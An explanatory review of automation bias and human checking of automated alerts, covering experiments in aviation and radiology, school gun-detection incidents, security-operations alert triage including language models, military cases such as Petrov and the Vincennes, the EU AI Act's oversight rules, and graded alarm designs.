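Suppose an aid is right in 95% of cases and an operator working alone is right in 70%. Suppose also that their errors are independent and the two possible answers are equally likely. The aid is right and the operator wrong in 28.5% of cases (0.95 × 0.30), and the operator is right and the aid wrong in 3.5% (0.05 × 0.70). When they disagree, the aid is therefore right 89% of the time. An operator who always defers will sometimes give up a correct answer for a wrong one, but deferring is still the best policy.

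If a ten-second look at another display would settle whether an alert is right, skipping it would be a sign of bias, because the available evidence includes anything the operator had time to check. The exception is when those ten seconds were worth more than preventing the errors the look would catch. By this test, the pilots who followed the false advisories were not biased. The Patriot crews of 2003 are harder to judge, because the Army had trained them to trust the system and some had little other information.

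### Missing what the instruments show

In the best-known experiment on automation bias, the people who made these errors had other evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people with and without a computer aid on a simulated flight task. The aid monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions, and was very reliable but not perfect. Aviation Today (2000) reports that 80 student volunteers took part, half of them with the aid.

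According to Aviation Today, students with the aid had a far lower response rate than students who relied on the instruments alone. The unaided group's success shows that the instruments held the necessary information and that students had time to read it, so reasonable deference to the aid is a poor explanation for the aided group's errors. However, the students were volunteers in a basic simulator, with no passengers and little experience of what a missed warning could lead to.

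Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots who flew aircraft with electronic cockpit displays. Telling pilots that they would be held accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other cues, and they made fewer errors. This is a correlation, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. When the pilots later explained their decisions, some reported remembering expected cues that had not been there. Looking at an instrument may therefore not be enough if the operator already expects a particular reading.

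In another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to make commission and omission errors. Training about automation bias reduced only commission errors, possibly because an alert reminds the operator to check, and omission errors happen when there is no alert.

### Attention and trust

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed complacency and automation bias together, which researchers had usually studied separately, and proposed a common explanation based on attention. Operators often have several tasks and cannot watch everything. If one system has been right for a long time, they can get more done by focusing on tasks that regularly require their attention. They then look at the system's raw data less often, or look without taking it in, and miss an error.

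In this account, people check least when a system's reliability is high and constant and when manual tasks compete for their attention. Checking less can be sensible. Suppose each check takes five seconds. An operator then needs 100 seconds of checking to find each error if the system is wrong once in 20 cases, and nearly three hours if it is wrong once in 2,000. Whether the checking is worthwhile depends on how bad the error would be and what else the operator could do with the time.

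Lee and See argue in their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, that trust guides how much people rely on a complex system because they cannot fully understand it. Their aim is appropriate reliance, which requires calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can do. An operator who trusts the system too much skips worthwhile checks, and one who trusts it too little discards correct alerts.

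Operators need to decide how far to trust a system for each job, because it may do one well and another badly. A baggage screener can reasonably trust an explosives detector to find most bombs, but should not treat the lack of an alert as evidence that a bag contains no knife. Trust can also rest on results that no longer apply, as it might if a hospital trusted a sepsis model because of how it performed somewhere with different patients.

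### Radiologists shown wrong suggestions

Radiologists look for small signs of disease in images that are often ambiguous, and many now use software that marks or rates suspicious areas. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard BI-RADS scale. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

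| Radiologists | Correct ratings after a right suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect, but even the very experienced group gave the right rating less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the AI was simulated, so the study measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, not how they work with a real product. The figures also compare ratings after right suggestions with ratings after wrong ones, so the drop combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. Measuring the harm alone requires ratings of the same images without any suggestion.

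In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists examine 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries, once with real detection software and once without it. On half of the scans, the software had marked at least one healthy artery as an aneurysm.

Without the software, the three least experienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 ratings of these false findings. With it, they were certain in only 7 of 30, and they recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans instead of 9. The very experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 ratings with or without the software. With only three people in each group, the study cannot show that experience always protects radiologists from being swayed by false alerts. Two readers said they would feel obliged to follow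 up a finding they doubted, in case of legal trouble. Teaching radiologists when to trust the software would not change that decision, because they already disbelieve the alert.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) found that experienced mammogram readers were less likely to spot a cancer the AI had missed when they were using the AI. The study tested ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, read the same images with it. In the 14 cases where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

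False prompts had a different effect. The AI wrongly marked 14 cases without cancer, and the readers correctly cleared 39% of them with AI, compared with 21% without it. These images looked suspicious to the readers even without a prompt. The software displayed any area that scored at least 10 out of 100, so a low score may have reassured the readers, although the study did not test this.

In the cancer cases that the AI missed, eye tracking showed that readers made 0.44 fixations a second with AI and 0.47 without it. In Hall (2026), *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Taib and colleagues attribute the missed cancers to a less thorough search. But a 6% drop in the fixation rate seems too small to explain the large drop in sensitivity. Readers may also have looked at some cancers and dismissed them because the AI had not marked them.

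Radiologists may still be better off with AI. Taib and colleagues deliberately included many AI errors in their test, and the software missed 14 of the 40 cancers. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists found breast cancer more accurately with AI while looking more at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. This shift could help when the AI marks the right place but do harm when it misses a cancer elsewhere. In the aneurysm study, the inexperienced readers found every aneurysm with the software's help and 69% without it.

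*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of radiography, found that correct AI feedback raised participants' accuracy by 13.4 percentage points and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8. For students, the figures were 13.0 and 9.6. If those effects stayed the same at every error rate, and all mistakes mattered equally, the participants as a whole would benefit from any AI that was right more than 26% of the time, and students from any that was right more than 42% of the time. A system can therefore cause automation bias and still improve average accuracy.

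### Identifying aircraft with an AI adviser

Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds, participants judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, and the participant could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, but chose at random whether its advice was right.

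The main result related people's background in AI (their factual knowledge, familiarity and experience) to how often they changed their answers after AI advice. The estimated probability of changing an answer was 20% for people with the least background, rose to 25% for those with more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

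The curve shows which participants relied on the AI but not which were biased, because a participant who changed a wrong answer to a right one counted the same as one who did the reverse. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing. People who perform that close to chance have good reason to accept advice from a system described as extensively tested.

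Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, came closer to measuring bias. They gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 young, university-educated people from the earlier survey. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. After adjustment for factors such as age and practice scores, the cadets changed to a wrong answer in about 8% of the rounds with wrong AI advice, and the survey group did so in about 18%. The study's headline figures of 3.9% and 9.0% are lower because they also count rounds in which the advice was right.

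Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain the difference, but their study cannot separate these from other causes. The cadets were already much better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right compared with 52% for the comparison group, and they took the survey three years later. Adjusting for practice scores helps, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

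The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make undue distrust far more common than automation bias. That figure is doubtful because the totals, 516 rounds for the cadets and 1,592 for the public, are about what we would expect if the study counted every easy round with AI advice. If it did, many of the "rejections" came from people whose first answer already agreed with the AI, so they had nothing to change.

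Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while the description made little difference to members of the public. The cadets' response resembles the calibrated trust that Lee and See recommend, but the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. The cadets' trust matched what they had been told, and they had little chance to discover that it was untrue.

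### Why better systems can make errors harder to catch

If people check a system less as it becomes more reliable, its remaining errors will be harder to catch. Those errors may also be more difficult in themselves, because developers tend to fix the obvious ones first. This does not mean that improving the system makes the final decisions worse. The result depends on how quickly checking declines, as these invented figures show:

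| Cases the system gets wrong | Errors the operator catches | Cases still wrong after the operator's check |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 2% |
| 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 30% | 0.7% |

Cutting the system's error rate from 10% to 5% makes the final result slightly worse in this case, because the operator catches a much smaller share of the errors. Cutting it to 1% improves the result, even though the operator now misses most of the remaining errors.

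Experimental evidence supports the decline in checking. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with a system that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied between high and low. The two systems differed in both the level and the steadiness of their accuracy, so the comparison cannot show which mattered, though Kahn and colleagues take it to mean that higher accuracy makes bias more likely. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* reproduces the effect of variable reliability in a computer model. This shows that the attention account can be made precise, but the model was built to explain existing findings and adds no new observations of people.

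The radiology studies give only indirect evidence that a run of correct results makes people less careful. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions but had no comparison group that saw errors from the start, so their study cannot show that the early success caused the later mistakes. The readers in the study by Taib and colleagues missed more cancers despite having limited experience with AI, so people can become less careful without first seeing a long run of correct results. A system's reputation may be enough. Many readers in the aneurysm study assumed that commercial software must be very sensitive and showed little concern about what it might miss.

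Other results count against a simple version of the claim. False aneurysm findings did not sway very experienced readers, and the mammography readers did better on images with false prompts than on the same images without prompts. *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, an opinion article by a breast radiologist (Pesapane), describes a July 2026 study in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection rate closer to that of specialists. People can evidently become less careful with a system in some cases and still do better with it overall.

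None of these studies followed the same operators as a system's errors went from frequent to very rare. Such an experiment would be difficult to run. If a system made one error in 10,000 cases, a participant who judged 500 cases would have about a 5% chance of seeing an error. Researchers would need 2,000 such participants to observe responses to about 100 errors.

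## Does a human check correct the system's errors?

Many organisations try to limit the damage from wrong alerts by having a person confirm each alert before anyone acts on it. This check helps more when the reviewer is accurate and doesn't make the same mistakes as the detector.

### The arithmetic of two stages

Suppose that the errors are independent, so that a mistake by the detector on a given object makes a mistake by the reviewer no more or less likely. The rates then multiply:

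combined hit rate = detector's hit rate × reviewer's hit rate

combined false-alarm rate = detector's false-alarm rate × reviewer's false-alarm rate

Take the detector that catches 99% of threats and flags 1% of harmless objects, when one object in 10,000 is a threat. Among a million objects, it flags 99 of the 100 threats and about 10,000 harmless objects. A reviewer who confirms 90% of the flagged threats and 5% of the flagged harmless objects passes on 89 threats and about 500 harmless ones. The share of alerts that are true rises from 1% to 15%, but the detector and reviewer together miss 11% of the threats, while the detector alone missed 1%.

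That reviewer is not worth adding, because raising the detector's threshold works better. In the equal-width model, the detector alone would then catch 91% of threats at the same 0.05% false-alarm rate, slightly more than the pair. A reviewer who confirmed 95% of threats and only 1% of harmless objects would be much more useful. The pair would then catch 94% of threats at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, while the detector alone would catch 82% at that rate.

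The multiplication assumes that the reviewer's error rates hold for the objects the detector flags, but those are the confusing ones. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 false alerts show something that looks like a weapon to a person as well as to the software. If the first reviewer confirms 80% of those and 5% of the rest, 1,250 false alerts get through instead of 500, and only about 7% of confirmed alerts are true. If the reviewer looks at the same picture as the detector and always reaches the same judgment, the review corrects no errors.

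Shared judgement does less harm to the hit rate, because a reviewer will wrongly dismiss fewer threats if those the software finds are also easy for people to recognise. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026), a theoretical paper, models the correlation between human and machine errors as a separate term.

Cazares adds a second stage to her imaginary cargo scanner, which flagged 90 of 100 threats and 500 of 10,000 harmless items. Staff send the 590 flagged items through a second, more expensive scanner and load everything else onto the aircraft. The second scanner raises an alarm for 88 of the 90 threats and 25 of the 500 harmless items. Together, the two scanners catch 88% of all threats, and 78% of the final alarms are true, compared with 15% after the first scanner.

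Most of that gain comes from scanning only the flagged items a second time, and little comes from better equipment. Cazares describes the second scanner as having a lower false-alarm rate than the first, but 25 out of 500 is 5%, the same rate. If its hit rate had also been the same, 76% of the final alarms would still have been true, because threats make up 15% of the items it receives, compared with 1% of the original cargo. The example does require the second scanner's mistakes to be unrelated to the first one's, since sending flagged items through the same machine again would mostly repeat the first result. The ten threats that the first scanner missed still go onto the aircraft, because the second scanner never receives them.

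### Experiments on people working with AI

A human reviewer usually sees the system's answer before giving their own, so their errors are unlikely to be independent of the system's. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments on how well people do with help from AI. They expressed each difference in performance in standard deviations (Hedges' g) so that they could average results from different tasks.

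People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations on average. If scores form bell curves of equal width, the typical person with AI outperformed about 74% of people without it. But the pairs did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that pairs beat the person by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was initially better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was initially better.

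This pattern makes sense if people are poor at spotting the machine's mistakes and sometimes overrule a more accurate AI. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists other human failures, such as not intervening when the system encounters an unfamiliar case.

Human-AI pairs did worse than their better member alone on decisions, which include threat detection, and better on creating content. However, *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the review found no overall gain or loss in studies from 2022 and 2023, so the average loss may not apply to newer systems.

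A later analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered only generative AI, such as language models, and drew on almost entirely different studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, the pair did worse than the better of the two working alone, with an effect size of 0.35. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but the researchers warn that such comparisons cannot establish cause.

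AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for this second analysis, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. Results also varied widely between experiments. The analysis excluded rule-based aids and simple classifiers, which most alerting systems use, so its averages are weak evidence about any particular alert.

Keeping a human reviewer can make sense even when the reviewer and the AI together do worse than the AI alone. At a school, an unreviewed alert could send armed police to a child, so a reviewer who stops most of those alerts may be worth some loss in overall accuracy.

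### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

Several American companies sell software that looks for guns in images from school security cameras. Baltimore County's public schools have a three-year, $2.6 million contract with one of them, Omnilert, whose software monitors about 9,500 cameras. School safety staff review each alert and either validate it, which means calling the police, or cancel it, which means nobody acts.

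The Baltimore Banner published school officials' timeline for the evening of 20 October 2025 at Kenwood High School:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7.04 pm | Omnilert sends an alert about a student outside the school |
| 7.05–7.06 pm | Safety staff review the alert and cancel it |
| 7.17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7.23 pm | Police arrive |

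Taki Allen, 16, had been holding a bag of crisps. Human review correctly ruled out a threat in about two minutes, but police still came and drew their guns on him.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated and reported in November 2025. According to the Banner's account, 15 people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal opened a link in a text message, watched the video and enlarged the picture of the student's hand. The Inspector General found that someone viewing the alert this way on a phone could overlook the message cancelling it. The principal reported noticing the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

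The Inspector General also found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand, and that it "did not show any bias". Allen's grandfather still believes race played a part in the software's alert and possibly in the principal's decision. School officials said administrators had received in-person training, but the investigators could not confirm this because nobody supplied attendance records.

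Sending the alert to 15 people undid the two-stage arrangement. If the two stages had run in sequence, the alert would have stopped with the staff who cancelled it. At Kenwood, other people already had the picture and could call the police themselves. If each of 15 recipients had an independent 2% chance of acting on a cancelled alert, the chance that at least one would act would be 26%. The Inspector General recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have everyone view them in Omnilert's app instead of by text message, and train school executives and police twice a year. According to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the report also found that the district loses control of the notifications once the police are involved.

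On 17 November 2026, Allen and three other students who were with him sued the school board, the county, Omnilert, the principal and others. No court has ruled on their claims. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, the complaint alleges that the alert had a 90% confidence rating and that Omnilert's monitoring team approved it before forwarding it. It also alleges that the principal sent the police officer a screenshot more than ten minutes after the cancellation, and that officers handcuffed and searched all four students.

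Omnilert gave the same account of the first review, saying that the image closely resembled a gun and that it was "verified and forwarded within seconds", according to CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*. Two groups of people therefore reviewed the alert and reached opposite conclusions, and the group that agreed with the software was wrong.

In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the students' lawyer, Lon Engel, says the principal overrode the alert's cancellation, but the Inspector General found that the principal had not seen it. Omnilert told the station that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". Engel also claims that the responding officers had the picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns.

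Engel puts the number of false alerts in the county at 12 a day. If that is right, there are more than 4,000 a year, although each of the 9,500 cameras produces only about one every two years on average. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* says that the suit cites the Inspector General's report as finding that more than 99% of alerts were false positives. The Banner describes the same finding as fewer than 1% of alerts requiring staff to contact the police. These are different claims, because an alert about a police officer's gun would be correct but need no response.

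### A clarinet, and the missing accuracy figures

In December 2025, human review failed to stop a false gun alert at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that the school uses software from ZeroEyes. When the software detects a possible gun, it sends the footage to the company's analysts, who confirm the alert before notifying the school or the police. In this case the software flagged a student's clarinet, but an alert still went out and the school locked down.

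The principal asked parents to talk to their children about "the dangers of pretending to have a weapon", which suggests that the student was holding the clarinet like a gun. If so, the same pose probably misled both the software and the analyst. More analysts looking at the same footage might not have helped, but a call to a teacher near the student would have.

The district pays $250,000 for the service and declined to tell reporters whether the service had ever stopped a real threat. Jacobs found that ZeroEyes had released little public data on its accuracy, its false-positive rate or the interventions it claims. Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, mentions a district where an AI system identified six real firearms. That count is not enough to calculate the system's hit rate, which also requires the number of guns it missed, or the share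 of its alerts that were true.

A miss can cause serious harm, and no reviewer can correct it. In January 2025, a gunman at Antioch High School in Nashville killed a student and wounded others. The school's gun detection system was running but gave no alert before the shooting began, according to Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026), so reviewers had no image to check. A survivor of the shooting is suing.

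Maryland is conducting a two-year study of how its public middle and high schools detect weapons and report them to the police. *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (Maryland Center for School Safety, 2025) covers the first year, when officials met with each local school system and recorded the kinds of equipment in use. Reviewers' decisions would be a good source of accuracy data if vendors published them along with the outcome of each alert and any guns that people found by other means.

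### How security analysts sort alerts

Computer security teams have much more practice at this kind of review. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 security operations centre workers and interviewed 21, from seven centres. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often gave false positives and two disagreed. Eighteen agreed that automated systems could not handle detection and first analysis without a person.

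In the interviews, analysts used "false positive" for both "false alarms", which have no real security event behind them, and "benign triggers", which correctly match a rule but have a legitimate explanation. An example of a benign trigger is an alert about an old, vulnerable version of Java that the company keeps because another program needs it. Analysts said that most of their false positives were benign triggers, which are a form of nuisance alert.

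This distinction explains much of what an analyst adds. The analyst closes the Java alert because they know something about the company that is not in the detector's data. A reviewer with such information is much less likely to make the same errors as the machine. Alahmadi and colleagues found that analysts need to know about the business, such as which hours people work, as well as the network. Analysts also start with the tools they trust most, and some alerts don't include a reason for the warning that they could check.

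The centres' managers chose the participants, and the sample was small and mostly British, so the study cannot show how common these views are. The study also measured what analysts think of alerts, and their explanations of closed alerts could be wrong. For example, an intruder using an ordinary administrator's tool would look like a benign trigger.

The 2013 theft of customers' card data from the retailer Target shows the harm that can follow when people mistakenly dismiss an alert. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that Target had recently bought a $1.6 million security tool, which detected the attackers' malware. Analysts in Bangalore noticed the alert and passed it to the company's security centre in Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had turned that function off. Many centres do the same, because an automatic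 response to a false alarm could interrupt the business.

### Language models as the second reviewer

Security teams can also give the first review to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text. The model reads an alert with its supporting records and decides whether to close the alert. Most of the figures published so far come from test environments, and they differ greatly.

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) gave models two sets of alerts to label as true or false. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, correctly labelled 98 of the 100 alerts in the first set, half of which were real attacks. In the second set, it correctly dismissed all 30 false alerts and recognised four of the five attacks. Four out of five is compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. Even a perfect score on the 50 false alerts in the first set is compatible with an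 error rate of nearly 6%, which would matter to a centre that receives thousands of alerts a day.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) used less tidy conditions. Its test runs included a service launch, a reorganisation and a holiday, all of which make legitimate users behave unusually. They also included attacks that left only weak traces. Over a day and a half, the underlying detector produced 114 alerts, of which 65 were true. A language model then reviewed each alert.

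| Measure | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms a day | 32.7 | 2.7–3.3 |
| Attacks with at least one open alert, out of 73 | 39 | 22–27 |

The model removed about 90% of the false alarms but closed between a third and a half of the alerts that showed it an attack. It lost roughly one attack for every three false alarms it removed. Attacks were far more common in the test than they are in practice, so a real centre would remove many more false alarms for each attack it lost. If the model behaved the same way there, the centre would still lose the same share of the attacks its detector had found.

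Part of the difficulty may be that a model often has only the records that set off the alert. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark in which the model starts from one alert and has to search a live log system for further evidence, as an analyst would. The second stage can therefore use evidence beyond the data that triggered the alert. Letting a model rank alerts while people decide which to close could also be safer, although people may never get to an alert at the bottom of a long queue.

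### Four military decisions

Military crews often review alerts within minutes, with incomplete information and under the threat of attack. The best-known success of a human check came on 26 September 1983, when Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre that received data from early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had caused the false alerts.

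Petrov said afterwards that he had not been certain. He thought that an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he knew that the satellite system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. His first reason was the most useful because it didn't depend on any sensor. A fault could easily produce five reported launches, but a planned attack was very unlikely to involve so few. People remember Petrov because he was right, but an officer who used the same reasoning to dismiss a small, real attack would have made a terrible mistake.

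On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system was tracking the Airbus accurately. Its recordings show the aircraft climbing along a civil air route and transmitting a civilian transponder code. But crew members had identified the aircraft as an Iranian F-14 fighter, and they told the captain that it was descending towards the ship.

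The Navy's investigators attributed the reports to stress and to what they called scenario fulfilment, in which people unconsciously make data fit what they expect. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the crew had been warned of possible air attack. The display also made the mistake easier, because the large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. An operator had to compare successive altitude readings on a small screen. Later analysts have suggested that track numbers added to the confusion. The system had given the airliner a new number and reused the old one for a different aircraft, which was descending.

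Petrov and the crew of the Vincennes both gave more weight to their expectations than to what a system reported. Petrov expected a war to begin differently, and the crew expected an attack. The Vincennes's recorded measurements were right, and the error came from people. A reviewer's expectations are independent evidence, since they correspond to the base rate in Bayes' rule, but they improve the decision only when they are roughly correct.

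The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea in December 2024. Both crew members ejected and survived. In a report published a year later, Navy investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was wrong in light of all the information available to him. They found that a lack of training between the cruiser and the rest of the carrier's strike group, and a lack of cohesion across the group, contributed to the error. They also criticised the lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up when a superior is about to make a mistake. The captain was in a room full of people who could have checked his decision, but they did not correct his understanding of what was happening.

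The loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026 is not yet evidence for or against human review, because U.S. Central Command's first announcement does not establish whether software labelled the jets as hostile, whether people misread a correct display, or whether anyone had time to check.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the companies that develop these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to stop the system.

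Article 14 also requires that the system enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness alone may achieve little, since training about the bias reduced mistaken actions but not missed events in the experiments by Skitka and colleagues. A stricter rule covers systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

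A second person's confirmation adds less protection than it seems to if both people compare the same pair of similar faces and make the same mistake.

The Act does not cover systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 14 would not apply to a warship's missile defences. It may not apply to school gun detection either, because the Act lists high-risk uses individually and software that detects objects doesn't clearly fit any of them. The staff who reviewed the Kenwood alert could already do most of what Article 14 requires. They interpreted the picture correctly and cancelled the alert, but Article 14 does not specify how a cancellation must reach everyone who received the original alert.

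These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

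## Which changes to alerts help operators decide better?

The AI Act requires that people be able to overrule a high-risk system, but it leaves developers to decide what information an alert should include. A binary alarm gives operators very little information, because the signal is the same whether the score is just above the threshold or far above it.

### Alarms that show how likely a threat is

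A likelihood alarm has several thresholds, so it might give a yellow warning for a doubtful case and a red alarm for a clear one. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed the idea in 1988. In their experiment, people tracked a moving target while also deciding whether sets of numbers contained a signal. A simulated monitor indicated how likely a signal was, using colour or synthetic speech. The graded alarms could improve performance on both tasks. The severity levels that the NTSB wants for tower conflict alerts would be a similar change.

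Extra thresholds give operators information that a binary alarm discards, though they don't make the detector more sensitive. That information helps if operators should respond differently to strong and weak evidence.

Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, compared binary and likelihood alarm systems while participants also worked on a second task. With the binary system, 43% of alarms were true, and participants responded to about 70% of them. With the likelihood system, 88% of red alarms were true and participants responded to 99% of them, while 29% of warnings were true and participants responded to 31%. Participants ignored more alerts overall with the likelihood system, but most of the alerts they ignored were false.

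In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk then tested whether a further stage would help. Forty-four students ran a simulated chemical plant. They calculated orders and, when a container set off an alert, had five seconds to decide whether to repair it, without being able to check it themselves. Thirty of every 100 containers were faulty, and each system had the same sensitivity and gave 68 alerts.

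| System | Signal | Share that were true | Number of alerts | Average number answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Red | 43% | 68 | 38 |
| Three-stage | Red | 88% | 16 | 16 |
| Three-stage | Yellow | 29% | 52 | 12 |
| Four-stage | Red | 88% | 16 | 16 |
| Four-stage | Amber | 50% | 18 | 12 |
| Four-stage | Yellow | 18% | 34 | 1 |

Students made the fewest wrong decisions with the four-stage system and the most with the binary one. The improvement came from fewer unnecessary repairs. The number of faulty containers they missed did not fall significantly.

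The experiment penalised both kinds of mistake equally, so the best policy was to repair a container only if the alert was more likely to be true than false. With the binary system, that meant ignoring every alarm, which would have produced 30 mistakes. With either graded system, answering only the red alarms would have produced about 18. The fourth stage therefore would not have reduced mistakes for someone who followed the best policy, but it helped the students, who almost stopped answering yellow warnings. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that the students may have treated yellow like green. In that case, a binary alarm with a higher threshold might have worked just as well.

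In threat detection, misses and false alarms usually do very different amounts of harm. In the three-stage system, about 15 of the 29 faults that set off an alert produced only a yellow warning, and students answered fewer than a quarter of those warnings. If a miss were ten times as bad as a false alarm, they should have answered all of them, because any alert with more than a 9% chance of being true would be worth answering. A yellow light could then lead operators to ignore alerts they should answer, although it would still help them choose which to examine first.

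Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested whether the best type of alarm depends on the system's accuracy. Students judged simulated subway baggage images with help from systems that were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. The binary alarm displayed "Danger" or "Safe", and the likelihood alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe". With the binary alarm, students' sensitivity (d′) rose with the system's accuracy. With the likelihood alarm, it was highest at 80% accuracy and fell to 1.87 at 90%, well below the 2.56 that the system achieved alone. Zhou recommends likelihood alarms for less accurate systems and binary alarms for accurate ones.

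That advice rests on only 18 datasets, six at each level of reliability. The two alarms did not differ significantly at 70% or 80%, so the evidence for preferring graded alarms with less reliable systems is particularly weak. The drop at 90% is also surprisingly large, given that only about 16 in 100 images had one of the two intermediate messages. A student who followed every "Danger" and "Safe" message and tossed a coin for the rest would have had a d′ of about 2.3. To do worse, students must have overruled some of the confident messages or done worse than chance on the doubtful images. In a group of six, one or two people could have changed the average a lot.

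Zhou also tested a mode that hid every image the system classified as safe. Students who used the 90% reliable system gave this mode the highest ratings, although it was set to hide three of every 30 prohibited items from them, so their ratings are a poor guide to its safety.

### When a system should decline to decide

A system can also refer doubtful cases to a person instead of labelling them. In papers published in 1957 and 1970, the engineer C. K. Chow showed that the system should label a case only when the expected harm from an error is less than the harm from a referral. If all errors are equally bad and a referral is a tenth as bad as an error, the system should label a case only when its label is at least 90% likely to be correct.

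The same reasoning works when a miss is worse than a false alarm. Suppose a miss does 1,000 units of harm, a false alarm 10 and a referral 1.

| Probability of a threat | Expected cost of clearing the object | Expected cost of an alert | Cost of referral | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | Clear |
| 5% | 50 | 9.5 | 1 | Refer |
| 95% | 950 | 0.5 | 1 | Alert |

With these costs, the system should refer every object whose probability of being a threat is between 0.1% and 90%. If it can't refer objects, it should sound an alert for any object whose probability is above about 1%.

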